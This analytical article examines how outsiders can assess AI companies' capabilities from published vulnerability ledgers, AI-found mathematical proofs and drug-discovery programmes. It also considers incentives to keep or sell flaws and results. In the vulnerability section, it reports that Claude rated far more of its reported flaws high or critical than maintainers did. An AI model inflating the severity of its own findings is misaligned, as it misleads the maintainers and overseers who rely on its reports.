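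Later Mythos models have stayed restricted, and Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations only after US officials approved. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its scheme for vetting security professionals and created three tiers of access, as Drew Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Vetted professionals can test the models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

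When it launched Mythos Preview, Anthropic made striking claims about the model's abilities that were hard to check. It said the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By June it said partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, searched for these flaws in the CVE list, a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a number. In April VulnCheck found 40 entries that credited Anthropic's researchers, and only one that mentioned Glasswing.

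A low count so soon after launch proves little, because coordinated disclosure keeps flaws out of the catalogue for months. There were also signs of the model's work in partners' products. Anthropic reported in May that a release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the model was finding many flaws, but he denied that it was better at this than other models. He also objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it.

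### The public ledger

By then, Anthropic had begun to publish more. On 22 May it opened a public list of flaws it had found in open-source software with Mythos and other Claude models. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the figures, points out that the list omits flaws that partners find and quietly fix in their own products.

Most entries show little more than a hash, a string of characters that a standard formula computes from a document. Anthropic publishes the hash of its full report on a flaw first and the report itself later, so anyone can compute the report's hash and check that it matches. Changing one word would give a completely different hash, so Anthropic can't rewrite the report unnoticed in between. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company adds severity ratings once it has told the maintainer about the flaw, and names the project and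 the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes.

Hashes prove less about dates, because Anthropic takes the date on each entry from its own records, and it can be earlier than the day the hash went online. They also can't prove that the list is complete. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, while Anthropic (2026) counted five times as many candidates on the dashboard that accompanies it:

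| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reports to maintainers after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Reports to maintainers without one | 3,225 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that only 217 entries in the ledger were marked as fixed. Another 4,866 flaws had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed, 193 were waiting to be sent, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Since September Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates but only 15 fixes. Garrity's own search of public records found 442 CVEs he could attribute to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent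 of the year's total, and attackers had used two of them.

Maintainers' experience supports part of the criticism. The team behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the severity ratings that Claude and maintainers gave the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. It also identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

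The complaint about fixes is weaker. Between September and November, the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208 to 629, while the number marked as fixed in the ledger rose by 15. The ledger probably lags because Anthropic reveals an entry only when its disclosure window closes. The 629 patched flaws are only about one in eight of those reported, but that share depends on how fast maintainers work as well as on how good the reports are. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability data and ended its post with an advertisement.

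Anthropic had not answered a request for comment when Infosecurity Magazine covered the dispute in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), but it addresses some of the points in its own notes. According to those notes, the "true positive rate" of 94.2 per cent includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, so the rate could rise while duplicates accumulated. Anthropic also writes that it lowered three of its totals in November after finding that many reports were duplicates.

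Anthropic has blamed the backlog on a shortage of people to check what its models find. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings straight to maintainers who ask for them. This reduces the delay but leaves maintainers to sort out the false alarms.

### Judging the model from the ledger

An outsider can be confident that Anthropic's models find real flaws in widely used software. Maintainers have confirmed and patched hundreds of these flaws, and Garrity could count many without relying on the ledger because fixes and CVE entries are public. But the totals combine Mythos Preview with later Mythos models and other versions of Claude, so they don't show what any one model can do.

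The rate of false alarms is much less certain than 94.2 per cent suggests. Outside firms had reviewed only 17 per cent of the candidates, and Anthropic sends them the most serious-looking ones first, so the sample isn't random. If none of the other 31,590 candidates were real, the share of real flaws among all candidates would be

6,009 / 37,966 = 16 per cent,

and if all of them were, it would be 99 per cent. The truth is probably nearer the top of this range than the bottom, but the curl team's results are a reason not to assume so. Anthropic also chose the firms, much as plants in Gujarat chose their auditors before the reform. The arrangement is safer here, because maintainers get the reports and can contradict them in public.

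The ledger doesn't show how many attempts the models made, because it counts candidates, which are possible vulnerabilities that a model has already flagged. Outsiders therefore can't tell how useful the models would be to an attacker with little computing power.

The ledger also can't show how many flaws the models missed. Someone who could run two different models on the same program could estimate this by a method that biologists use to count fish. If one model finds *A* flaws, the other finds *B*, and *C* are common to both, the program contains roughly

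*T* = *A* × *B* / *C*

flaws. Suppose the first finds 100 and the second 80, with 40 in common. The total would be about 200, so the first model missed half. This assumes that the searches are independent. Similar models tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes *C* too large and the estimate of *T* too low. Still, a tester with access could get a useful answer in this way, or could use a benchmark of known flaws. On one of these, CyberGym, Anthropic says that language models went from finding under 20 per cent of the flaws at the beginning of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026.

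Some flaws are missing because Anthropic hasn't reported them yet. It says that it and the firms have confirmed many bugs that they haven't had time to send. Based on the table, there could be up to about 4,100 of these, the difference between the 6,009 that firms confirmed and the 1,862 reported after review, although some will be duplicates. For now, outsiders have to trust Anthropic to protect these unfixed flaws from theft and not to use them.

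### If a company sold the flaws

There is no public evidence that any leading AI company sells vulnerabilities to brokers or governments. Anthropic sells access to its models and reports flaws to open-source maintainers free of charge. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders models and a tool for scanning their own code, with $1 billion in credits, and OpenAI's disclosure policy says it generally won't take part in bug bounty programmes. Smaller firms come closer to selling discoveries. XBOW, a start-up whose AI looks for flaws automatically, reached the top of the US rankings on the bounty platform HackerOne in 2025, but the software makers who paid it wanted to fix the flaws. A secret sale to a government would leave no public record, so the lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring.

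Selling to a single buyer who wants secrecy could pay far more than a bounty. Let *v* be what the flaw is worth to that buyer each month, and *r* the chance in any month that someone else finds it and the maker fixes it. The flaw lasts 1/*r* months on average, so it is worth about

*v* / *r*.

A flaw that brings in $50,000 a month until it is fixed is worth $5 million if the chance of a fix is 1 per cent a month. If AI raises that chance to 10 per cent, the flaw is worth $500,000, which is still five times a bounty of $100,000. The bounty would pay more only if the chance were above 50 per cent.

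The seller would have to get around Arrow's paradox, since describing a flaw to a buyer before being paid gives it away, but brokers and their suppliers already manage this. They often agree on instalments that stop if the maker fixes the flaw. A company paid this way would benefit if the maker never learned of the flaw, and it could choose not to report it.

It would also have a reason not to sell access to its model, since customers might use it to find the same flaws. Suppose a company holds 100 flaws worth $50,000 a month each, and selling access would raise *r* from 2 to 10 per cent. Each flaw would fall in value from $2.5 million to $500,000, and the whole stock would lose $200 million. Publishing evidence of the model's ability could also lower the flaws' value, by prompting software makers to search their code more carefully.

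But $200 million is less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue from metered use in the first nine months of 2026. No company of that size would give up selling access to trade in secret flaws. It would also be selling ways to attack its own customers, and many of the flaws would be in software it uses itself. A small specialist firm with one very good model and a government as its main client would be more tempted, and the public would already know much less about such a firm.

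Selling a search to the software's own maker avoids this conflict, because the maker wants the vulnerabilities fixed. But the search is still a credence good, and a seller paid by severity would earn more by rating vulnerabilities as generously as Claude did.

### Government secrecy and the duty to report

A US agency that learns of a flaw faces the same choice between using it and having it fixed. The White House published the rules for this, the vulnerabilities equities process, in November 2017. If a newly discovered flaw isn't publicly known, the agency submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency, which alerts other agencies with an interest. A board of officials from the security, intelligence and civilian departments then considers how widely used the product is, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and how useful it would be for intelligence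 or police work. The members try to agree, and vote if they can't. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the government tells the product's maker. If they decide to keep it secret, they review that decision every year.

The process binds agencies but not the companies that supply them. The rules also allow agreements with private partners that restrict disclosure, so a seller could make secrecy a condition of sale. The public learns little about the results. The first official count showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, but not how many it kept secret.

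When a company instead sells the government access to a model, agencies find the flaws themselves. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon has been using Mythos to find and patch flaws across the government. New flaws it found in commercial software would ordinarily go through the process.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, not to the public.

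The reporting duty applies to a product's manufacturer, not to others who find flaws in it. An AI company that discovers flaws in other companies' products does not have to report them under this rule, whether it keeps them to itself or sells them, but it may do so voluntarily. It must report attacks on its own products, such as a desktop app.

From December 2027, the Act will also require a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product, including an open-source component, to tell whoever maintains that component. This will cover some of the flaws that an AI company's models discover, because the company's products contain a good deal of open-source code. It will not cover flaws in software that the company examines but does not use in its products.

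## Mathematical proofs and algorithms

Anyone can check some mathematical results in minutes, whereas a software maintainer may need days to find out whether a reported flaw is real. On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim that certain maps built from polynomials can always be reversed. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, recounts that Alpöge posted it on social media with links to an online calculator. His map turns three numbers into three others. It sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it cannot be reversed. Other mathematicians confirmed the result within a day.

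The people who checked the map did not have to trust Anthropic, but the check did not show them how Alpöge found it. The result would have been the same whether he succeeded on the first try or the thousandth. Outsiders could investigate further in this case, because Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* identifies the model as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells. They could give Fable similar problems and count its successes. They had fewer ways to investigate the bigger results of the autumn.

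### Checking 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. If true, it tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he found with Claude. He published it without a paper, as 175,187 files of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step.

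A small program called a kernel does the checking. If it accepts every step, the theorem follows from the axioms "regardless of how the proof was found", as Maier (2026) puts it in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Nobody has to read the 17 million lines. But someone does have to make sure that the code proves the right theorem, and Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out how volunteers did this within a day:

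- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem he proved was identical to Mathlib's statement.
- Several kernels, some of them by other programmers in other languages, accepted the proof. They worked from an inert copy, so that malicious code hidden in the files could not interfere.

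Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, published logs of their own checks, which both ran using Anthropic's Claude Code. This is not a serious weakness, because the kernels rather than Claude checked the proofs, and anyone can repeat the runs without Claude.

The proof is therefore correct, though in late November nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end. Maier reports that a prose version was over 250,000 pages long and that Alpöge chose not to publish it. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three companies' AI models, but it rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof about 76,000 lines long, which passed the same kinds of check.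 Mathematicians will probably come to understand the argument as it gets shorter, but they won't learn from it how much computing power Claude used or how many other approaches failed.

### What the companies disclosed

Anthropic handled another result differently, by giving a proof from an internal model to two outside computer scientists, Alman and Vassilevska Williams. They turned it into *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), a paper on two standard problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. All-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. According to two well-known hypotheses, no method could lower these exponents.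 The new method lowers them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

Vassilevska Williams has said that she and Alman did not come up with the proof. They cut unnecessary steps, added missing citations and strengthened the result, for instance by removing the method's reliance on random choices.

On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reported that a committee of five outside experts had accepted the proof. But in its own account, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee faulted OpenAI for not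 properly crediting the earlier human work behind it. A proof checker could not have caught this because it checks only whether the steps are valid.

Failing to credit earlier work is unfair to the people who did it, and it also makes the model harder to judge. If most of the ideas were already in the literature, the model did less than readers of the headline would think.

| | Riemann hypothesis | 3SUM and shortest paths | Yang–Mills |
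|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude, version not stated | Unnamed internal Anthropic model | OpenAI model, version not known |
| Could the public use it? | Not known | No | Not known |
| Computing cost | No figure known | No figure known | No figure known |
| Failed attempts | No count known, but Alpöge gave a dated list of steps | No count known | No count known |
| Human share | Alpöge guided the approach, and Claude led near the end | The model found the proof, and two academics improved it | No named human authors; too little credit for earlier work |

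The companies have sometimes disclosed more than this. In September, OpenAI solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI's figures, quoted by Simon Willison, agents using an internal model worked on it for about 88 hours and used about 130 billion output tokens, out of about 300 billion for all the problems they attempted. At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million, though the cost of running the internal model is unknown. Readers can at least tell from these figures that an amateur couldn't have afforded the work.

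Anthropic was also fairly open about an August result on the zeta function, which an unreleased version of Claude found after someone asked it to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the model used 60 sub-agents, or helper copies, and went through 650 failed ideas. So a company can count its model's failures when it wants to. Anthropic also had two of its own mathematicians examine the work and published a Lean proof.

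### One success in ten attempts or ten thousand

A published proof, like a count of announced software flaws, sets only a lower bound on what a company's models, staff and computers can do together, because the company may have harder results that it hasn't announced. The proof also doesn't show how often the company's attempts succeed.

Suppose two companies each publish one proof, and mathematicians consider the two problems equally hard. Company A's model succeeded once in ten attempts and company B's once in ten thousand. Each attempt cost $1,000.

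| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Published proofs | 1 | 1 |
| Attempts | 10 | 10,000 |
| Estimated success rate | 10% | 0.01% |
| Total cost | $10,000 | $10 million |
| Chance of solving a similar problem in ten more attempts | 65% | 0.1% |

Outsiders see only the top row, but the bottom row shows how much more useful A's model would be to a thief with $10,000 to spend.

A single success gives only a rough estimate of a company's success rate, even to someone who knows the number of attempts. With 95 per cent confidence, A's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 per cent. But B's could be no higher than about 0.06 per cent, so the two ranges don't overlap. If each company published its number of attempts, outsiders could tell which had the higher success rate.

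Hexagon, a new server for papers that have not yet been through peer review, could ask contributors about failed attempts, though a company that disliked the question could post its paper elsewhere. Hexagon already requires contributors to state how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which overturned another standard assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems, carries the labels "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts", and credits "an internal research Claude model".

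A company may also spread its attempts over many problems. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. They would show a much higher success rate if OpenAI had tried 1,000 problems than if it had tried 100,000.

With earlier results, one could ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, who points out that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky is right that a target named beforehand is better evidence than one chosen afterwards, but the companies have presumably tried other famous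 problems too, without announcing their failures.

Outsiders who knew only the earlier results expected the proof much later than it came. A week before it, the forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus was 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters don't update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026.

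A proof is also weak evidence of a model's abilities outside mathematics. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind this proof to work on anything a computer can test, including improving AI. Kai Williams thinks that may be right, but he also thinks the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, leaving models that can solve the hardest problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Outsiders could start testing this immediately if they had access to the model.

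A discovery by an internal model doesn't prove that the model is better than the public ones. Vassilevska Williams argues that the internal model was unnecessary for 3SUM and APSP. She had worked for years on the approach that Claude used, and one of her students had written up their unsuccessful attempts by March 2023. She says that two simple prompts to Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1, along with those notes and the right papers, would have been enough. But she already knew which approach worked when she wrote the prompts, and choosing an approach is a large part of research. Both models are on sale, so anyone can test her claim, but nobody outside Anthropic can test whether the internal model needed the same hints.

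### Why companies give theorems away

These results would have earned very little if the companies had tried to sell them. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1.6 per cent of the steps, before counting any overhead in the new method. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and thousands of published results assume it. Its $1 million prize is about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

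The companies get prestige instead, which helps them recruit researchers and advertise their models. Their bylines fit this. Kakaes (2026), in *Transformation*, notes that OpenAI has signed its recent mathematical results as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Google DeepMind still prints its researchers' names, which probably does more for the researchers' careers. Disclosing a proof also carries little risk, because readers can admire it without learning anything that would help a rival copy the model.

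The Riemann proof came out the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut on 19 November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Alpöge rejects the suggestion that the proof was timed to raise the share price. The order of events supports him somewhat, because a company with that aim would have done better to announce the proof before selling its shares.

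### Results worth keeping secret

Companies have more reason to hide a mathematical result if it saves money. If a company spends $50 billion a year on computing, a method that cuts the bill by 1 per cent saves it $500 million a year. Publishing the method would give competitors the same saving, and patents protect algorithms poorly. The company could use the method in its own data centres for years without outsiders noticing.

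A company might even hide that it is working on a problem. OpenAI began its work on Navier–Stokes on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later connected to Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who were working on the same problem. OpenAI's agents had a solution by 5 September. If a rumour can make a team lose its lead in four days, a company has good reason to keep secret which problems its models are attempting, and outsiders then never hear about the ones the models fail to solve.

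A faster attack on encryption would be more dangerous. Much of the internet's security depends on the difficulty of factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply together to make a very large number. Anyone who could do this quickly could impersonate websites and intercept what people send to them. The finder can't just follow the rules for software flaws, because there is no single maker to warn and replacing the encryption everywhere would take far longer than 90 days. A company might therefore keep such an attack secret for a while to protect the public, but it could give the same reason for secrecy if it were selling the attack to a government.

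In late November, rumours spread that one or more of the leading AI companies had found a fast way to factor large numbers, and cryptographers formed an emergency group. On 30 November, *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way* (Pearl, 2026) reported that newly published Anthropic papers had dispelled the rumours. The findings were remarkable to specialists, but using them would require computers that don't exist yet. Outsiders couldn't settle the matter until Anthropic published. A company can't prove that it has no fast method, though a company that had one could prove it without revealing how it worked, by publishing the factors of a number too large for anyone else to factor.

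No leading AI company appears to have published a policy on when it would withhold a mathematical or cryptographic result, and there is no confirmed case of one withholding such a result permanently. The closest case is a short delay in releasing the Riemann proof. Alpöge's timeline for the proof ends on 16 November, four days before he released it, and he has said that a constraint limited when he could announce it. He didn't say what the constraint was, but the limits on what a company may say around a share offering are a likely explanation.

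The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence, because a secret of this kind can last for decades. By 1974, IBM engineers working on the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that banks and governments later used widely, knew of a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. They designed the cipher to resist it and, after talks with the National Security Agency, kept the attack secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir found it independently and published it around 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM team, did not confirm until 1994 that the company had already known about it.

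## Drug candidates and biological findings

A company that sells a medicine has to tell regulators and doctors a great deal about it, unlike the owner of a secret algorithm. But patents protect new molecules well, which is probably why AI companies have gone further towards owning results in drug discovery than in mathematics or software security. None of them sells a medicine yet.

### Isomorphic Labs

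Isomorphic Labs comes closest to being an AI company that sells only discoveries. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, founded it in 2021 within Google's parent company, Alphabet. The company built on AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence.

Researchers could run AlphaFold 2 themselves because Google DeepMind published the code. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules. At first outsiders could use it only through a website that limited what they could ask, and when the code came out six months later, it was for academic use only. Isomorphic has kept its current system private. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026), this system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), also estimates how tightly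 a compound will bind to its target, which helps chemists decide which compounds to make. In February 2026, less than five years after DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code, Isomorphic published test scores for IsoDDE but too little about the method for others to rebuild it.

Isomorphic designs drugs for partners and for itself. In January 2024, Eli Lilly agreed to pay it $45 million up front and Novartis agreed to pay $37.5 million. The two deals could bring in another $2.9 billion if the drugs reach agreed milestones, plus royalties. Only the upfront payments were certain, and they made up less than 3 per cent of the potential total, excluding royalties.

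Investors have put in far more. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a $5 billion funding round on 17 November, its second multibillion-dollar round in six months (Taylor, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*). That brought the total raised over three rounds to $7.7 billion. Two days later, Isomorphic signed a research deal with the drugmaker Merck, according to *Milestone Monday* (Eluri, 2026). Merck, called MSD outside North America, will combine its data with Isomorphic's engine to look for cancer drugs (Robinson, 2026, *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*).

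Isomorphic received all this money before it had any results from human trials. The company reports positive preclinical results, from work done before human trials, in its own cancer and immunology programmes and in those it runs with partners. Large investors may have seen the data in private.

IsoDDE is a specialised tool, so outsiders lose less by being unable to test it than they would if a general model such as Claude were no longer sold. But investors have given Isomorphic billions because of a model it doesn't sell, which makes it seem less likely that AI companies will have to be open with the public to raise money.

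### OpenAI's royalty idea

OpenAI has talked about taking a share of its customers' results. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of "value sharing". The Information reported that she suggested OpenAI could take a licence to a drug a customer discovered with its technology. A blog post by Friar also mentioned licensing and prices based on outcomes, and some reports took this to mean that OpenAI would claim part of what ordinary users discovered. Kevin Weil of OpenAI denied this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*, he said Friar meant possible agreements with large organisations, which is "not something we're doing today".

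On 3 February Sam Altman described an arrangement in which OpenAI would cover a drug company's AI costs and "get some royalty" in return. He too said that OpenAI had no such partnerships, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026), and the company doesn't appear to have announced one since.

In *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, Albergotti (2026) argued the next day that drug companies would refuse. Drugs that AI helped to design do better than others in phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, but are no more likely to win approval. The bottleneck is the trials, which keep getting more expensive. He compared the proposal to giving Stephen King a free copy of Microsoft Word in return for a share of his next book. In July, Bilodeau (2026) was more cautious in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*,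 noting that few such drugs had reached trials and that their phase 1 advantage might not last.

A rough calculation supports Albergotti's conclusion, though for a different reason. Suppose a successful drug earns $1 billion a year for ten years, and OpenAI gets 2 per cent of that and discounts future income by 10 per cent a year. Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis, says a candidate takes about 12 years to reach approval, and puts the success rate at 8 per cent. On these figures, OpenAI's royalty on one new candidate is worth about $3 million today. Narasimhan thinks AI could help cut the wait to seven or eight years and might double the success rate. With an eight-year wait and a 16 per cent success rate, the royalty would be worth about $9 million. A thousand such agreements would be worth about $9 billion, roughly a third of what Anthropic earned from metered use in the first nine months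 of 2026. Royalties on this scale could supplement the sale of access but not replace it.

Royalties would also attract the wrong customers. A company confident in its candidate would rather pay for tokens than give up 2 per cent of sales, so OpenAI would tend to attract companies that doubted their candidates or had no money. Altman replied that some research will need so much capital that OpenAI might think of itself as an investor. Investing makes sense for a start-up that can't afford the computing, but OpenAI would then be earning a return on its money as much as on its model.

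In October, OpenAI acquired Orchestra Bio, whose AI agents help drug companies manage development (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*). OpenAI is combining it with Rosalind, OpenAI's models and tools for the life sciences. OpenAI didn't disclose the price, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio to Develop AI Tools for Drug Programs* (2026).

### Anthropic's own drug programmes

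Anthropic also began by selling tools to drug companies, with Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025. In April 2026 it bought Coefficient Bio, a start-up whose website contained no information about its technology. *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million* (Muppidi and Palazzolo) attributes the price to one unnamed person, and *Anthropic’s $400M acquisition of Coefficient Bio signals a deeper push* (Buntz, 2026) adds that Anthropic paid in stock. Coefficient had fewer than ten employees, so the reported price was over $40 million per employee.

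Anthropic launched Claude Science, a workbench for researchers, in June and said it would also start its own drug programmes. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports that these would cover early research on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. Anthropic said it was doing this because the work fitted its mission and would teach it how to build better models and tools for the rest of the industry.

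Anthropic then bought Mithril Medicine, a company with one full-time employee. Reports differ on the date because the purchase took place in July but Anthropic didn't disclose it until 27 October, in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026). For three months, the public didn't know that Anthropic owned drug candidates. One hint came on 18 September, when Reuters' *Exclusive-Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) revealed that the company had a laboratory for physical biology. Anthropic announced the purchase the day after it filed to sell shares, and Ellis-Taitt (2026), in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*, considers that timing significant.

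Mithril's founder, Cody Tranbarger, used Claude to coordinate experiments at 11 outside laboratories. He is working on two rare forms of muscular dystrophy in which muscle cells lose their connection to the tissue around them. His treatment is an antibody that binds to the muscle cell with one arm and the surrounding tissue with the other.

One of the two programmes has early results in mice. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026), mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated mice. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one in the high-dose group. If that group also had eight mice, a survival gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in seven. The grip strength result is more encouraging, but it is far from evidence that the drug would help children. Human trials could begin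 in late 2028 at the earliest.

Anthropic has released more numbers about its partners' work. *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*, by 龙, summarises results from several of the six organisations involved. For Divergence Labs, which is developing a treatment for food allergies, Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs in a month with little human help. Early screening found three that bound to IgE, the antibody behind allergic reactions, and 20 that could strip IgE from immune cells. Readers can learn more about the model from these figures than from a single promising molecule, but they would also need to know how many of the 35,000 designs the laboratory tested.

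An August experiment came closer to giving a success rate. Claude designed binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target, for 15 targets and succeeded with 14. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that Anthropic reported the results itself but had two outside laboratories test the proteins, and that it didn't use its most capable model. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that Claude did as well as leading human experts or better. Anthropic published these numbers while it was selling Claude to scientists, who might buy more of it as a result. A company that sold only the proteins would have had less reason to report the failure.

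| | Isomorphic Labs | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells drugmakers access to models or tools | No, designs drugs with them | Yes | Yes |
| Own drug candidates | Yes, for cancer and immune diseases | None known | Yes, for two muscular dystrophies |
| Income from discoveries | Up-front payments from partners | None as of February 2026 | None reported separately |
| Furthest stage | Preclinical | None known | Mice |

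CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* quotes Anthropic's investor prospectus on AI "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia". For now this is an ambition. Even if Mithril's leading candidate enters trials in 2028 and succeeds, it is unlikely to earn anything before the 2030s.

### What becomes public on the way to a medicine

The law requires the owner of a drug candidate to disclose information at several stages. The table follows a typical candidate in the United States.

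| Stage | What becomes public | What it shows about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | Whatever the company chooses to publish | Whatever the company chooses to publish |
| Patent application | The molecule, how to make and use it, and the human inventors, normally 18 months after the first filing | Nothing, unless the applicant volunteers it |
| Permission to start trials | Usually nothing | Nothing |
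| Trial registration | The drug, the disease, the number of participants and what doctors will measure; often results later | Nothing |
| Approval | Reviewers' reports, with trade secrets removed | Something only if AI produced evidence for the application |
| Label | Uses, doses, side effects and main trial results | Nothing |

Rentosertib is a treatment for a lung disease from the AI drug company Insilico Medicine. Its trial records describe the doses and the tests of lung function. Outsiders know that AI chose the drug's target and designed the molecule because Insilico reported this in journals, though no rule on trials required it to.

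Trials do reveal failures to outsiders, unlike the announcement of a proof. Bilodeau describes an AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS, from the company Verge Genomics, that got no further than an early trial. Anyone can learn that the drug failed, but not whether the AI chose the wrong target, the molecule was poor or the disease was too hard to treat.

An outsider could in principle count the successes and failures of all the candidates that one company's model designed, but this would take a very long time. If the usual success rate is 8 per cent and the model doubles it to 16 per cent, the outsider would need final results for about 110 candidates to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. By then, the company would have replaced the model many times. The count would also leave out every design that failed in the laboratory, because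 it would begin only when candidates entered trials.

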